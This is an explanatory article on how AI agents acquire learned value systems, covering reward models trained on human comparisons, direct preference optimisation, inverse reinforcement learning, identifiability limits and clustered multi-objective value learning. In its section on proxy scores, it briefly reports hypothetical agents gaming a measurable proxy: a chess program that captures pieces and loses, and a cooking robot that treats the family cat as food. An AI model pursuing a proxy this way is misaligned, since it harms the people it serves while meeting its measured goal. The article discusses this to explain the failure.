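# Learned value systems for AI agents: how they are built, how they settle trade-offs and where they fail

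## What it means for an agent to have a learned value system

An artificial agent is a computer system that observes its surroundings, chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. Chess programs, robot vacuum cleaners and language models that book flights are all agents. Most jobs given to agents involve more than one thing people care about, so the agent needs an internal measure of which outcome is better. A programmer can write this measure by hand for a simple job, but for harder ones designers train a neural network (a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers) on data to compute it.

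A value system is the relative importance that a person, group or agent gives to different values, such as safety or honesty. Researchers often write it as a list of weights. An agent has a learned value system when it learned in training how to weigh one value against another. The agent may give each outcome a single score or a separate score for each value. In a language model, the value system may be a pattern of preferences that emerged during training without anyone designing it.

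Suppose a company uses an agent, a program that chooses routes for its delivery van, and cares about both speed and safety. Three routes lead to the customer, each scored from 0 to 10 on both measures. Route A scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, Route B scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and Route C scores 4 for each. To choose a route, the agent also needs a rule for trading speed against safety, and two people who agree on all six scores can still disagree about that rule. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) poses much the same problem with an airport taxi that has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use.

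A company that builds a learned value system for a self-driving van follows a fixed sequence of steps. It first collects data, such as thousands of pairs of trips, each with a dispatcher's verdict on which trip went better. It then trains a network on the verdicts until the network can score trips outside the data. A network that predicts people's preferences in this way is called a reward model. If the network scores speed and safety separately, a trade-off rule combines the scores into one ranking. Further training then adjusts the part of the agent that chooses the turns, so that its trips score higher. A mistake in the dispatchers' verdicts can affect every later step, but customers see only the van's final behaviour on the road.

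### States, actions and rewards

The terms for this process come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the field's standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), sets out the main terms, and the van can illustrate them.

A state is the situation the agent faces, such as being in a delivery van at the depot at 8.40 in the morning with one parcel aboard. An action is a choice open to the agent in that state, such as taking the high street or the ring road. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions. It can involve chance, so researchers write π(a|s) for the probability of taking action a in state s. For example, a policy might take the ring road from the depot with probability 0.9. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions, in this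 case from the depot to the customer's door. In a language model, the state is the text so far, and each action adds a little more text.

Reward is a number assigned to an outcome or a step, and training adjusts the policy to collect more of it. Suppose the company sets a reward of −1 for each minute on the road, −2 for the ring road's toll and +20 for a delivered parcel. The ring road always takes 13 minutes, so the total reward for that trip is 20 − 13 − 2 = 5. The high street takes 12 minutes when it is clear, for a total of 8, and 22 minutes when it is blocked, for a total of −2. If it is blocked half the time, its average is 3.

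Those averages, 5 and 3, are action values: the total future reward to expect after taking a given action. The ring road has the worse start, since the toll falls due in the first minute, and the better action value. In symbols, the total reward from one moment onwards is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards further off. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step counts for 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. (The van's totals use γ = 1, which shrinks nothing.) The action value is the average of G over everything that might happen next, given the action and the policy that the agent follows afterwards:

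q(s, a) = E[G | state s, action a].

Rewards come straight from the environment, but an agent has to estimate action values from experience. Sutton and Barto regard efficient methods for doing so as the most important component of almost all the algorithms they cover. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate for every state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate a small way towards the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. Suppose the estimate for the ring road is 2. The van turns on to it and receives −3 for the first minute and the toll, and the best estimate from there on is 8. The target for the update is therefore −3 + 8 = 5. If each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the target, it rises from 2 to 2.3, and many more trips will bring it close to 5.

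A utility function also assigns numbers, but to whole outcomes, for example 1 for a parcel delivered on time, 0.6 for a late one and 0 for a crash. The only requirement is that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Rewards arrive step by step along a trajectory, and expressing a utility function as a sum of rewards requires an extra assumption.

### Three things called "value"

Textbooks, engineers and philosophers all use the word "value", and they mean different things by it.

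In ordinary speech, a value is something people care about, as the delivery company cares about speed and safety. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 articles on fitting AI systems to human values and found that definitions of values, where the articles gave any, varied widely. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticize researchers for usually substituting preferences, rewards or utilities for values, although people form their preferences from their values and the two can differ. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, illustrate the difference with an example from negotiation theory in which two friends are choosing a restaurant. One prefers Indian food and the other prefers Italian, and a system that recorded only these preferences would report a conflict.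 But the first friend cares about spice and the second cares about noodles, so a Thai restaurant would suit them both.

In reinforcement learning, "value" usually means expected future reward, like the 5 and the 3 above. These numbers depend on the roads, the policy and the rewards the company set. If the company raises the toll penalty from 2 to 5, the ring road's action value drops from 5 to 2 and the high street becomes the better choice, even though what people at the company care about hasn't changed.

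Engineers also use "value" for the number that a network outputs, which is an estimate and can be wrong. If all the training trips took place in August, when the high street is clear, the network will output 8 for the high street. In term time the true value is 3, but the agent will still choose the high street over the ring road, which has a value of 5.

The network's output can differ from the expected reward, as it does in September. The expected reward can also differ from what people care about. That gap is large in this example because the company's rewards cover minutes, tolls and parcels but leave out safety, so even a perfect estimate of the expected reward would ignore safety. It helps to use "value" alone for what people care about, and "action value" or "score" for the numbers.

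### Why designers learn values instead of writing them down

To add a penalty for danger by hand, the company would have to say what counts as danger (a near miss with a cyclist? a legal speed on an icy road?) and how many minutes each kind is worth. Sarma and Hay's general argument for learning is that human values are complex and often conflict, so a hand-written version will be slightly off, and that a slight error does more harm in a more capable agent because it is better at achieving whatever goal it has. They favour a system that starts out uncertain about human values and learns more about them by observing what people do.

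A related argument is that designers can't anticipate every situation an agent may get into, a problem McKinlay and colleagues call "unforeseen instantiation", after the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A written rule covers the cases its writer thought of, but a network gives some answer in other cases too, and that answer may be sensible if the data were good.

Designers who write rules for an agent have to foresee the situations it will face. If the agent learns instead, its training data has to cover those situations. Sutton and Barto point out that, for an agent that interacts with the world, it is often impractical to get labelled examples of good behaviour that are both correct and representative of every situation it must act in. Observed behaviour is also ambiguous. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that the same choices fit both a person who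 competently pursues one set of preferences and a person who consistently acts against the opposite set. Favouring simpler explanations does not rule out the second one, so any system that infers values from behaviour has to start with an assumption about how the two are related. The case for learning is still stronger than the case for hand-written rules in a job like driving in traffic, but it rests on the weakness of those rules.

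### Proxy scores and unfamiliar situations

Whether designers learn a value system or write it down, training optimises what it can measure. A measurable score that training optimises in place of what people intend is called a proxy score. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game.

Sarma and Hay describe a household robot that cooks for a family and whose goal covers nutrition but not the family's attachments. The robot correctly works out that the family's cat is nutritious and, without any malice, gives no weight to their love for it. Sarma and Hay concede that odd behaviour in other tasks would probably give some warning first. They add that pets and food animals are hard to tell apart, since on a farm the same animal can be both.

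Suppose the robot's makers trained and tested it only in homes without animals. The nutrition score and the family's wishes might agree on every meal in those homes, so testing there would not show that they differ. The difference would first appear in a home with a cat. A difference between the situations in training and those in use is called a distribution shift, and the August high street is another example. A faulty proxy and a distribution shift can each cause errors without the other. The chess program's proxy is wrong even in familiar situations, while a score that was right throughout training can go wrong on new inputs. The two faults are worst together, because the shift exposes an error that testing could not have revealed.

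### When preferences add up to a utility function

All of this assumes that the preferences to be learned are consistent. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly how consistent preferences must be for a utility function to represent them. Their theorem has four conditions and applies to preferences over lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. The fruit-and-chocolate examples are from Bowling and colleagues.

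- *Completeness.* Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Being equally happy with an apple and a banana is allowed; having no view is not.
- *Transitivity.* If an apple is at least as good as a banana, and a banana at least as good as chocolate, then an apple is at least as good as chocolate.
- *Independence.* Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an equally weighted coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails, whatever the weighting.
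- *Continuity.* If the apple is best, the banana next and the chocolate last, some weighting of the coin makes a flip between apple and chocolate exactly as good as a banana for certain.

Preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, Σ pᵢu(oᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of outcome oᵢ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with holiday destinations. Suppose you like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. If you would be just as happy with Bangkok as with a lottery that gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4. Utilities of 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff would work equally well, because only the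 relative distances matter. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't justify adding your utilities to somebody else's. It implies that people with such preferences choose as if they had calculated u, not that they actually do so.

People have disputed every condition. Transitivity has the best-known defence, which is that someone with circular preferences will pay a little to swap each item for the next, and can end up with the first item again and less money. Completeness seems harder to defend when the options differ in kind, such as enabling two more people to read and helping two more people reach the age of sixty. Continuity implies that you would accept some tiny risk of death for ten dollars. Many people deny that they would, but they take such a risk when they cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note.

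Many people violate independence in an experiment by the economist Maurice Allais. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version has 100 tickets. One option pays $2,400 on every ticket; the other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. When the prize on tickets 35 to 100 is cut to nothing in both options, many people choose the option with the $2,500 prize. No utility function allows both choices. After cancelling what the options share, the first choice requires 0.34u(2400) > 0.33u(2500) + 0.01u(0), and the second requires the reverse. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states more generally that preferences no utility function can represent must break at least one of the four conditions.

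Bowling and colleagues answer that a person's goals may be consistent even when the way they pursue them is not. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it is less reassuring to someone training a network, because the network learns from what people actually chose.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) identifies an additivity condition that preferences must meet, in addition to the other four conditions, before a plain sum of rewards can express them. Bowling and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the utility of a trajectory must satisfy u(step, then the rest) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(the rest). Suppose residents want the van to alternate between two streets, to spread the noise. After the high street on Monday they prefer Mill Lane on Tuesday, and after Mill Lane on Monday they prefer the high street. The formula cannot express this preference, because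 Monday's reward is the same whichever street the van visits on Tuesday, so Monday's choice cannot reverse the ranking of Tuesday's streets. Adding the previous day's street to the state solves the problem.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward number rules out values that people cannot compare or measure on one scale. A trained network hides this limitation. If it outputs one number per outcome, it ranks every pair of outcomes and never ranks them in a circle, because numbers are always ordered that way. The trained score will therefore contain an exchange rate between minutes and near misses, even if some dispatchers had no settled view on how many minutes a near miss is worth and others contradicted themselves from one day to the next.

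## Training a network to score outcomes from human comparisons

A dispatcher who watches recordings of two van trips can usually tell which went better, but few could say that one deserves 6.2 and the other 4.8. Reward models therefore usually learn from comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled this approach to deep neural networks, training agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. They found that in some tasks people gave comparisons more easily than numerical scores, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning.

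### Collecting the pairs

In these experiments, a contractor read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then watched pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour. Each clip lasted one or two seconds. The contractor could pick either clip, call them equally good or decline to compare them. The program stored each pair with a label that put a weight of 1 on the preferred clip, or 0.5 on each clip for a tie. It left out pairs the contractor declined to compare.

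Contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare two clips, and a task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand. The agent kept training as the answers came in, so later clips showed its newer behaviour. The program trained several reward models and chose the pairs of clips on which their predictions differed most, though in some tasks this made the results worse. With language models, engineers usually sample two responses to the same prompt and ask a person which is better.

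### From labels to scores

The labels say which outcome won, and the network has to output scores. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the two:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two outcomes. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If trip a scores 2 and trip b scores 1, the formula gives a probability of 0.731 that a dispatcher will prefer a. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

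Training adjusts the network to make the labels people chose as probable as possible. It does this by reducing a loss, which for one pair is −log P, where P is the formula's probability for the label the person chose. The loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313 if the dispatcher preferred a, and −log 0.269 = 1.313 if the dispatcher preferred b.

The gradient is the slope of this loss with respect to each score, and training moves the scores in the direction that lowers the loss. When the label agrees with the prediction, the slope has size 0.269. If each update moves the scores by a tenth of the slope, a rises from 2 to 2.027 and b falls from 1 to 0.973, so the gap widens. When the label disagrees, the slope has size 0.731, and a falls to 1.927 while b rises to 1.073. The scores therefore move almost three times as far when the label disagrees with the prediction as when it agrees.

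These pushes cancel out when dispatchers prefer a in 73.1% of comparisons, so the gap settles at 1 for that level of agreement. For 90% agreement, it settles at 2.2. If every dispatcher prefers a, the formula puts no limit on the gap. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people occasionally slip even when the choice is obvious. The predicted probability then never goes above 0.95. At a gap of 10, a single contrary label adds about 3 to the loss instead of 10, so one slip distorts the scores much less.

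The gap between two scores therefore measures how consistently people choose, which is different from how much they care. If every dispatcher prefers a trip that is 30 seconds shorter and otherwise identical, training pushes the two scores far apart. It pulls the scores together when the same dispatchers split evenly between a fast trip with a near miss and a slow one without, although much more is at stake. An even split can also occur either because dispatchers disagree with each other or because each one wavers, and the formula treats both cases the same way.

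A single scale also forces the predicted preferences to be consistent with each other. If three quarters of dispatchers prefer trip a over trip b, and three quarters prefer b over c, the formula must predict that nine tenths prefer a over c. Real dispatchers may not behave like that, in which case training finds the scores that best fit the labels overall.

### A language model with one output

Most reward models for text start as language models. A language model's last layer turns its internal activations into one number for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and these numbers determine how likely each token is to come next. To make a reward model, engineers replace this layer with one that outputs a single number. The network reads the prompt and the whole response, and the new layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the activations at the final token. A real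 model has thousands of these activations, but with just three, of 0.5, 2 and −1, and learned weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.1, the score would be 0.5 + 1.6 − 0.1 = 2.

In training, the same network scores both responses in a pair, the difference between the scores goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, and the gradient adjusts weights throughout the network. Because the same weights score every response, a label on one pair also changes the scores of responses that nobody has compared. This lets the network score new text, but it can also spread quirks in the labels or biases left over from the original language model.

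A reward model's single score doesn't show what produced it. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a modified reward model, trained on the usual kind of comparison data, whose score is a weighted sum of many features. Some features have a recognisable meaning, such as text about privacy and respectful communication. An engineer can see which features raised a score and change their weights. Another language model, GPT-4o, named the features by describing the texts that activated each one, so the names are only as reliable as those descriptions.

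### The reward implicit in a trained policy

After training the reward model, engineers usually train a language model to write responses that score highly. They also penalise it for moving too far from its starting policy, because the reward model is accurate only for text similar to its training data. Training then maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy in training and π_ref the starting policy. KL divergence, the second term, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the responses that the new policy gives, and it is zero if the policy hasn't changed. The number β sets the price of moving. The policy that maximises this total has an exact formula:

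π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose only two responses are possible, the starting policy gives each a probability of 0.5, their scores are 2 and 1, and β is 1. The formula multiplies the starting probabilities by e² and e¹, which gives 3.69 and 1.36, and divides both by their sum, 5.05. The trained policy therefore gives the better response a probability of 0.731 and the worse one 0.269. Lowering β to 0.5 weakens the penalty for departing from the starting policy and raises the better response's probability to 0.881.

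Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this formula round so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. In the example it is log(0.731/0.5) = 0.38 for the better response and log(0.269/0.5) = −0.62 for the worse one. Each is 1.62 below the original score because it leaves out β log Z(x). But the gap between them is still 1, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap. We therefore don't need to estimate Z(x), which for real text is a sum over every possible response and takes a great deal of computation to estimate.

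Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, puts the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Before the first update, the model is identical to the starting policy, so every implicit reward is 0, and every pair has a predicted probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.693. Each update makes the preferred response more probable and the other less probable, and is weighted more heavily when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate without this weighting. With it, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning in sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

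*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and more stable training as advantages of DPO, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still sets out the same loss and derivation. Rafailov and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that the implicit reward can represent any reward that fits the Bradley-Terry formula, up to a constant for each prompt. So an agent trained with DPO has a learned score even though no part of it was built to output one. Computing that score requires both the trained policy and the starting policy, and a different starting policy would give a different score for the same behaviour.

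### Inferring rewards from behaviour

The delivery company may also have years of records of where its human drivers went. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers a reward that would explain such records. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces how economists independently developed very similar mathematics for inferring what consumers want.

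Ng and Russell looked for a reward under which the expert's behaviour beats every alternative by a clear margin. Real behaviour is too inconsistent for that, since even good drivers sometimes take a bad road. Later methods assume that a person usually picks the better action, and that the probability of picking a worse one falls exponentially as its value drops. For two actions, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with action values in place of scores.

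Suppose a driver takes the ring road (13 minutes and a toll) on 70% of trips and the high street (17 minutes on average, no toll) on the rest. A maximum entropy algorithm starts with a weight of zero on both minutes and tolls, so it predicts the driver will use each road half the time. That would average 15 minutes and 0.5 tolls per trip, but the driver actually averages 14.2 minutes and 0.7 tolls. The algorithm therefore lowers the weight on minutes, raises the weight on tolls and recalculates the predicted behaviour, repeating this until the predicted averages match the real ones.

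In this example it stops at about −0.2 per minute and +0.05 per toll. These weights reproduce the driver's behaviour perfectly but imply the driver enjoys paying tolls. Weights of −1 per minute and −3.15 per toll fit equally well. Records from other roads with other tolls would distinguish between the two sets of weights, which is why large and varied data help a great deal. Rawat and Rust describe a system for Google Maps that fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

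An inferred reward can also be more useful than a copy of the behaviour. In an experiment that Rawat and Rust cite, researchers trained simulated four-legged robots on demonstrations and then disabled two of their legs. A robot that had learned to imitate the demonstrations failed completely, but one using a reward inferred from them could learn a new way to crawl.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes some comparison methods as an alternative to classical inverse reinforcement learning, which has the same aim. The main difference is that a driver who gives demonstrations must be able to drive well, while a dispatcher who compares trips only has to recognise good driving. Comparisons can therefore be used for tasks that nobody can demonstrate, such as a backflip by a robot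 whose body is nothing like a human's. They can also teach the network which of two bad trips is worse, while a good driver's records contain few bad trips. The maximum entropy algorithm has to work out what the driver would do under each new guess at the weights, which takes a lot of computing when there are many states, whereas a reward model needs only the two outcomes and the label. However, behaviour records are often free, and they show what people do when the choice has consequences.

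### What more data cannot settle

Some properties of the scores remain undetermined however many labels or trips the company collects. The simplest is their overall level. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability of preferring the first outcome as scores of 2 and 1, so no comparison can distinguish the two pairs. Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to an average of zero for this reason. When the network scores responses to prompts, the constant added to the scores can differ from one prompt to the next. A score of 3 for a poem and 2 for a tax answer therefore does not mean that the poem is better, because the labellers never compared them.

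Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, suggest that ambiguity in a learned reward is harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. For example, adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt is harmless when the scores are used to pick the best response, because the same response still scores highest.

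Adding a constant to the reward for every step can change which behaviour is favoured without changing the predicted labels. Suppose dispatchers compare one-minute clips of a van's driving. Rewards of −1 per minute and +1 per minute predict the same labels, since each gives both clips the same amount. On whole trips, the first reward favours a 13-minute route over a longer one, while the second favours staying out as long as possible. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that this can happen in any task whose length varies, including the many tasks that end on success or failure.

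Behaviour records leave more than a single constant undetermined. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that expert behaviour fixes the reward only up to an arbitrary number attached to each state. For instance, a reward could add 3 when the van reaches a bridge and subtract 3 when it leaves. Ignoring discounting, the two always cancel, so the best route is the same. But suppose the algorithm credits the 3 to the turn by the church, because that turn has always led to the bridge. If the council reroutes the road so that the turn no longer leads there, the van still gains 3 for turning but never loses 3 for leaving the bridge, and the inferred reward now favours a pointless turn.

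Economists often solve this problem by assuming that they know the reward for one action in each state. In a study of serial fiction readers, researchers set the reward for giving up on a story to zero and measured the other rewards against it. Rawat and Rust warn that this is "far from innocuous", because a wrong assumption still fits the observed behaviour perfectly and causes errors only in new conditions. Observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments is safer and leaves only an overall constant undetermined, but it isn't always possible.

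### A maximiser and a minimiser who act alike

All these results assume that the person acts more or less sensibly. Without this assumption, the same choices fit a person who wants something and a person who wants its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* by dividing a person into a reward R and a planner, whatever process turns the reward into actions. An observer sees only the actions and has to infer both parts from them.

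Suppose a reward function R gives the ring road 5 and the high street 3. A driver who always maximises R takes the ring road. A second driver has the reward −R, which gives the ring road −5 and the high street −3, but always picks the option with the lowest reward, so they also take the ring road. The two drivers make the same choice in every situation, so we cannot tell them apart by observing more of their choices. Any reward can fit any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. For example, a planner that ignores its reward and simply produces the observed actions is compatible with any reward.

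The sensible explanation is not much simpler than the perverse one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Putting a minus sign in front of each part turns the sensible pair into the perverse one and adds almost nothing to the program. Pairs such as the planner that ignores its reward are among the shortest of all. The true description of a person is probably longer, because it has to include every bias in detail. For example, people who have just thought about the last digits of their social security number will pay more or less for goods depending on those digits, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the point about minus signs, given a reasonable programming language, but they conjecture that the true description is longer and support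 this with examples like the one above.

Their poker example is less artificial. Alice holds a full house, and only one unlikely hand would let Bob beat her, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the odds that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. If we could read the procedure in her head, we might see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour, but we would also need to know which parts of her brain represented the cards.

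The same problem affects comparisons, because choosing a clip is also an action. If you reverse the sign of every score, and also reverse the Bradley-Terry formula so that people tend to pick the lower score, every loss stays the same. Designers therefore have to assume that dispatchers tend to choose the trip they prefer. Nobody seriously doubts this, but the labels can't confirm it.

### Assumptions that break the tie

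Researchers usually assume that people make random errors, and fewer of them when the difference between options is large. Both the Bradley-Terry formula and maximum entropy methods depend on this assumption, which rules out the perverse driver. With enough data, random errors average out, but systematic errors remain. If dispatchers consistently prefer trips with smoother video, the network will learn to score smooth video highly, and more labels will only increase its confidence. Assuming a fixed rate of random errors, as Christiano and colleagues did, does not help.

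Another approach assumes that people's errors fade with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a person who is still learning what works, and infers the reward from choices that improve over time. This assumption suits a new driver, but some errors last. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies people who repeatedly choose between options with unknown success rates and discount evidence against what they already believe. It proves that such a person can get stuck on a worse option forever.

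Designers can also model a particular bias if they know which one to look for, but Biechy and colleagues show that they may be unable to identify it from behaviour. Suppose a person notices only half of their successes. Options that work 80% and 60% of the time will seem to work 40% and 30% of the time, so the person will act exactly like an unbiased person whose options really work at those lower rates. An observer who sees only their actions cannot tell the two apart.

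An observer can sometimes detect a bias by experiment. If the observer makes a favourite option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person gives it up, while someone who discounts bad news carries on. But this means deliberately making things go wrong for the people whose preferences the system is supposed to serve. It also doesn't detect the bias of someone who fails to notice half of their successes, since that person notices every failure and gives up the option as an unbiased person would.

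## Giving each value its own coordinate

A reward model trained on pooled comparisons gives each outcome a single score, even when the people making the comparisons disagree. Suppose ten dispatchers compare a fast trip with a slower, safer one. Six mildly prefer the fast trip and four strongly prefer the safe one. If everyone picks the trip they prefer, the fast trip wins 60% of the comparisons and its Bradley-Terry score is 0.41 higher. The gap would be the same if the four cared a hundred times more than the six, because each label records only which trip the dispatcher chose.

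The strength of a preference affects the labels only if people with mild preferences make more mistakes. If the six people who prefer the fast trip did so by 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and the four who prefer the safe trip did so by 5, the fast trip would win only 44% of the comparisons. The safe trip would then rank higher because the six made more mistakes.

The reward model's input also doesn't include who gave each label. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2024), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell use the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input. Lee, Kweon and colleagues note in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) that the 2024 method captures uncertainty in the reward but does not adapt the reward to individuals.

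Designers could ask people how strongly they feel. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, let labellers spread probability over the possible answers instead of picking one. But people who know their answers will be pooled have a reason to exaggerate, so the method also needs to charge labellers in a way that makes honesty their best strategy.

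One score could not serve every dispatcher, even if the agent had learned the 60–40 split exactly. An agent that always takes the fast route satisfies 60% of dispatchers, and one that picks at random in proportion to the votes satisfies 52% on average. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, using a 51–49 split over a chatbot's answers, and argue that the model's choice of answer should depend on who is asking. A van carrying two people's parcels cannot adapt to each of them in this way, because it can take only one route, but a separate score for each value would at least show what they disagree about.

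### Named coordinates

A reward model can output a vector, a list of numbers with one entry, called a value coordinate, for each value. Suppose a trip has three stretches that score (2, 1), (3, −1) and (1, 2) for speed and safety. These add up to (6, 2) for the whole trip. Another trip scores (3, 4). A dispatcher who gives speed a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 scores the trips at 4.8 and 3.3, and prefers the first. A colleague with the opposite weights scores them at 3.2 and 3.7, and prefers the second. They agree on which trip was faster and which was safer, and disagree only about how much each value counts.

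Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, learn these two parts separately. The link between a value's name and the outcomes that serve it is its grounding. They define a grounding as a set of rankings of trajectories, one for each value. A reward vector R represents the grounding if its total along each trajectory τ reproduces those rankings:

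G(τ) = Σ R(s, a)

A person's value system is their overall ranking of the trajectories. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that a weighted sum can represent it:

score of τ for person j = w₁G₁(τ) + w₂G₂(τ) + …

The weights are positive and add up to 1. A society's value system consists of one shared grounding, several sets of weights, and an assignment of each person to one set. People who share a set of weights form a cluster.

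The shared grounding is a strong assumption. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues defend it by pointing to fields such as medicine, where people nearly agree on what the values mean, and to surveys in which people differ widely on how much each value matters. The assumption would fail for the van if half the dispatchers thought driving at a legal speed on an icy road was safe and the other half did not. The learned safety coordinate would then be a compromise that matched neither group's idea of safety.

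Three measures of how well the result fits use the share of trajectory pairs that two rankings order differently. Coherence is 1 minus the average share on which the learned ranking for a value differs from people's own rankings for that value. Representativeness is the same calculation for overall rankings, with each person compared to their cluster. Conciseness is the share of pairs on which the two most similar clusters differ. If two clusters order 95 out of 100 pairs the same way, conciseness is at most 0.05 and one of them adds little.

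The algorithm looks for clusters that minimise (1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness). Conciseness can at most halve this ratio, so predicting people's choices matters more than keeping the clusters distinct. Coherence takes priority over both, because training could otherwise improve predictions of overall choices by distorting what safety means.

1. People compare pairs of trajectories, once overall and once for each value.
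2. The algorithm assigns each person to the cluster that best predicts their overall choices, adjusts the reward vector and the weights to fit the answers, and repeats. It makes random changes to escape poor solutions, and merges clusters whose weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value.
3. Once coherence and representativeness reach 0.85, the agent starts to act. Its policy takes a set of weights as an input, so one network can serve every cluster.
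4. At regular intervals, people compare trajectories from the agent's recent behaviour. The algorithm revises the clusters, the weights and the reward vector, and the policy continues training on the new rewards.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this in two small simulated worlds. In one, firefighters balance professionalism against saving lives above all else, and 15 simulated people hold five sets of weights between them. In the other, a car balances reaching its destination against safety and comfort, and 28 simulated people hold 14 sets between them. The table compares the new method with one that learns only from a fixed set of comparisons, and with an earlier method that collects comparisons during training but does not look for clusters. The last column gives the largest loss, over all possible weights, from using the clusters' policies instead of the best policies known.

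| World and method | Representativeness | Coherence for each value | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters, fixed comparisons | 0.915 | 0.860, 0.858 | 46.7 |
| Firefighters, earlier method | 0.922 | 0.863, 0.920 | 1.24 |
| Firefighters, new method | 0.968 | 0.967, 0.951 | 0.17 |
| Car, fixed comparisons | 0.771 | 0.775, 0.682, 0.628 | 18.6 |
| Car, earlier method | 0.890 | 0.884, 0.750, 0.649 | 1.78 |
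| Car, new method | 0.908 | 0.886, 0.883, 0.748 | 1.52 |

The method with fixed comparisons predicted 91.5% of overall choices in the firefighters' world, but the policies trained on its rewards were useless. Accuracy on a set of comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a reward vector is good enough to train an agent. The new method usually found four clusters of firefighters instead of five, and four to six for the car instead of 14. Sometimes two clusters with different preferences led to the same policy.

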